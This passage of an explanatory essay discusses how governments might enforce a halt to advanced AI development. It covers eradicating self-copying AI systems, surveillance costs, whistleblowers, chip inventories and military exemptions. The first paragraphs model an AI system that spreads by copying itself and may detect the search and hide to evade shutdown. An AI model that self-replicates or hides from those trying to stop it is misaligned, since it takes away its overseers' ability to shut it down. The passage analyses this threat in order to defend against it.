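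Defenders might not have to find every copy at once. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten hours. If defenders need 30 hours on average to find and remove a copy, it makes three more first, and the system spreads. If they need only eight hours, each copy makes 0.8 of a new one on average. Starting from 1,000 copies, the next generation would have about 800, the tenth about 107 and the thirtieth about one. But a single surviving copy could start the spread again if defenders eased their search, and a system that detected the search might hide and stop copying itself for a while.

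The difficulty of shutting down every copy of a model depends heavily on the model's size. A copy that needs sixteen H100s is too large for a laptop and has to run in a data centre, where someone pays for the electricity and can disconnect the hardware. A smaller model can be hidden in many more places, and better algorithms let smaller models do more. Vermeer thinks local cut-offs could have been enough for the incidents so far.

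### The price of enforcement

The measures that make a halt hard to evade are also the most intrusive. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis list tracking important researchers' locations and employers, and monitoring their computers. They acknowledge that their proposals would mean a "significant expansion of international governmental authority", but argue that governments would need far more invasive measures if they waited until dangerous models were widely available. They hope to exempt home computers, but not if very capable models have already spread or if dangerous work has come to need little computing power.

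That defence is persuasive for a short halt. Over a long one, as algorithms improved, governments would have to monitor smaller computers or watch researchers more closely, so the surveillance would probably grow even if they acted early. It would help to put a time limit on the powers and require governments to justify each extension.

An authority that could stop every large data centre would have enormous power over companies and countries. The June order shows that people can easily suspect a political motive even when officials stop only one company's models. Supporters answer that uncontrolled AI development could also concentrate power, perhaps in one company or in an authoritarian government with unmatched means of surveillance. Both dangers are serious, and the second does not reduce the first. As with a panel inside one country, requiring several rival governments to approve a stop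 would make abuse harder, but it would also make it harder to stop AI systems when necessary.

A long halt would also delay medicines and other inventions that more capable AI might help produce. Governments could reduce this loss by allowing existing models to run, or by developing chips that can run models but not train them efficiently, but some discoveries may need the models that the halt prevents. Stopping Fable 5 for a few weeks on thin evidence was a limited mistake, but a twenty-year halt to the whole field would need much stronger evidence and regular reviews of whether the danger had passed.

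Secret projects would be the hardest to catch, but they need people, any of whom might expose them. Suppose a secret project employs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one person exposes it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If harsh punishment reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of exposure falls to about 39%. Whistleblowers are therefore a much better safeguard in open countries than in closed ones, which makes an agreement less attractive to the open countries. AI that automates research could weaken this safeguard everywhere, because a project that needs only 20 people has far fewer who might talk.

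### What governments would still have to trust

Inspectors start from the list of chips that each government gives them. If those lists left out 1% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, the missing chips would equal about 200,000 H100s. That would be enough for a serious secret project if one government could gather them. Sales records would help inspectors find gaps, but records of smuggled chips are unreliable, and a government may not know about every chip inside its own borders.

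Military data centres would be another difficulty. Governments are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors examine the computers they use to plan their defences, yet a large exemption for the armed forces would give each side a place to hide a training run. Inspectors could measure a military site's electricity use from outside, which would show how much computing was possible there, but they would have to trust the government about what the computers were doing.

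Trust might be easier to build if each government believed that uncontrolled AI was dangerous to itself. Reynolds described the race as largely a competition between the United States and China. If both governments mainly feared losing that race, each would look for ways around an agreement. Inspections could reassure them more easily if both mainly feared losing control of their own systems, because both would already want to stop.

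Even if inspections were perfect, governments would still have to decide how to respond to a violation. Suppose inspectors found that a large country had secretly resumed training. The other members could impose sanctions, resume training themselves or attack the data centre. Sanctions might not work before the training run finished, and resuming training would end the halt. A government thinking of cheating would try to guess whether the others would accept the consequences of stopping it.
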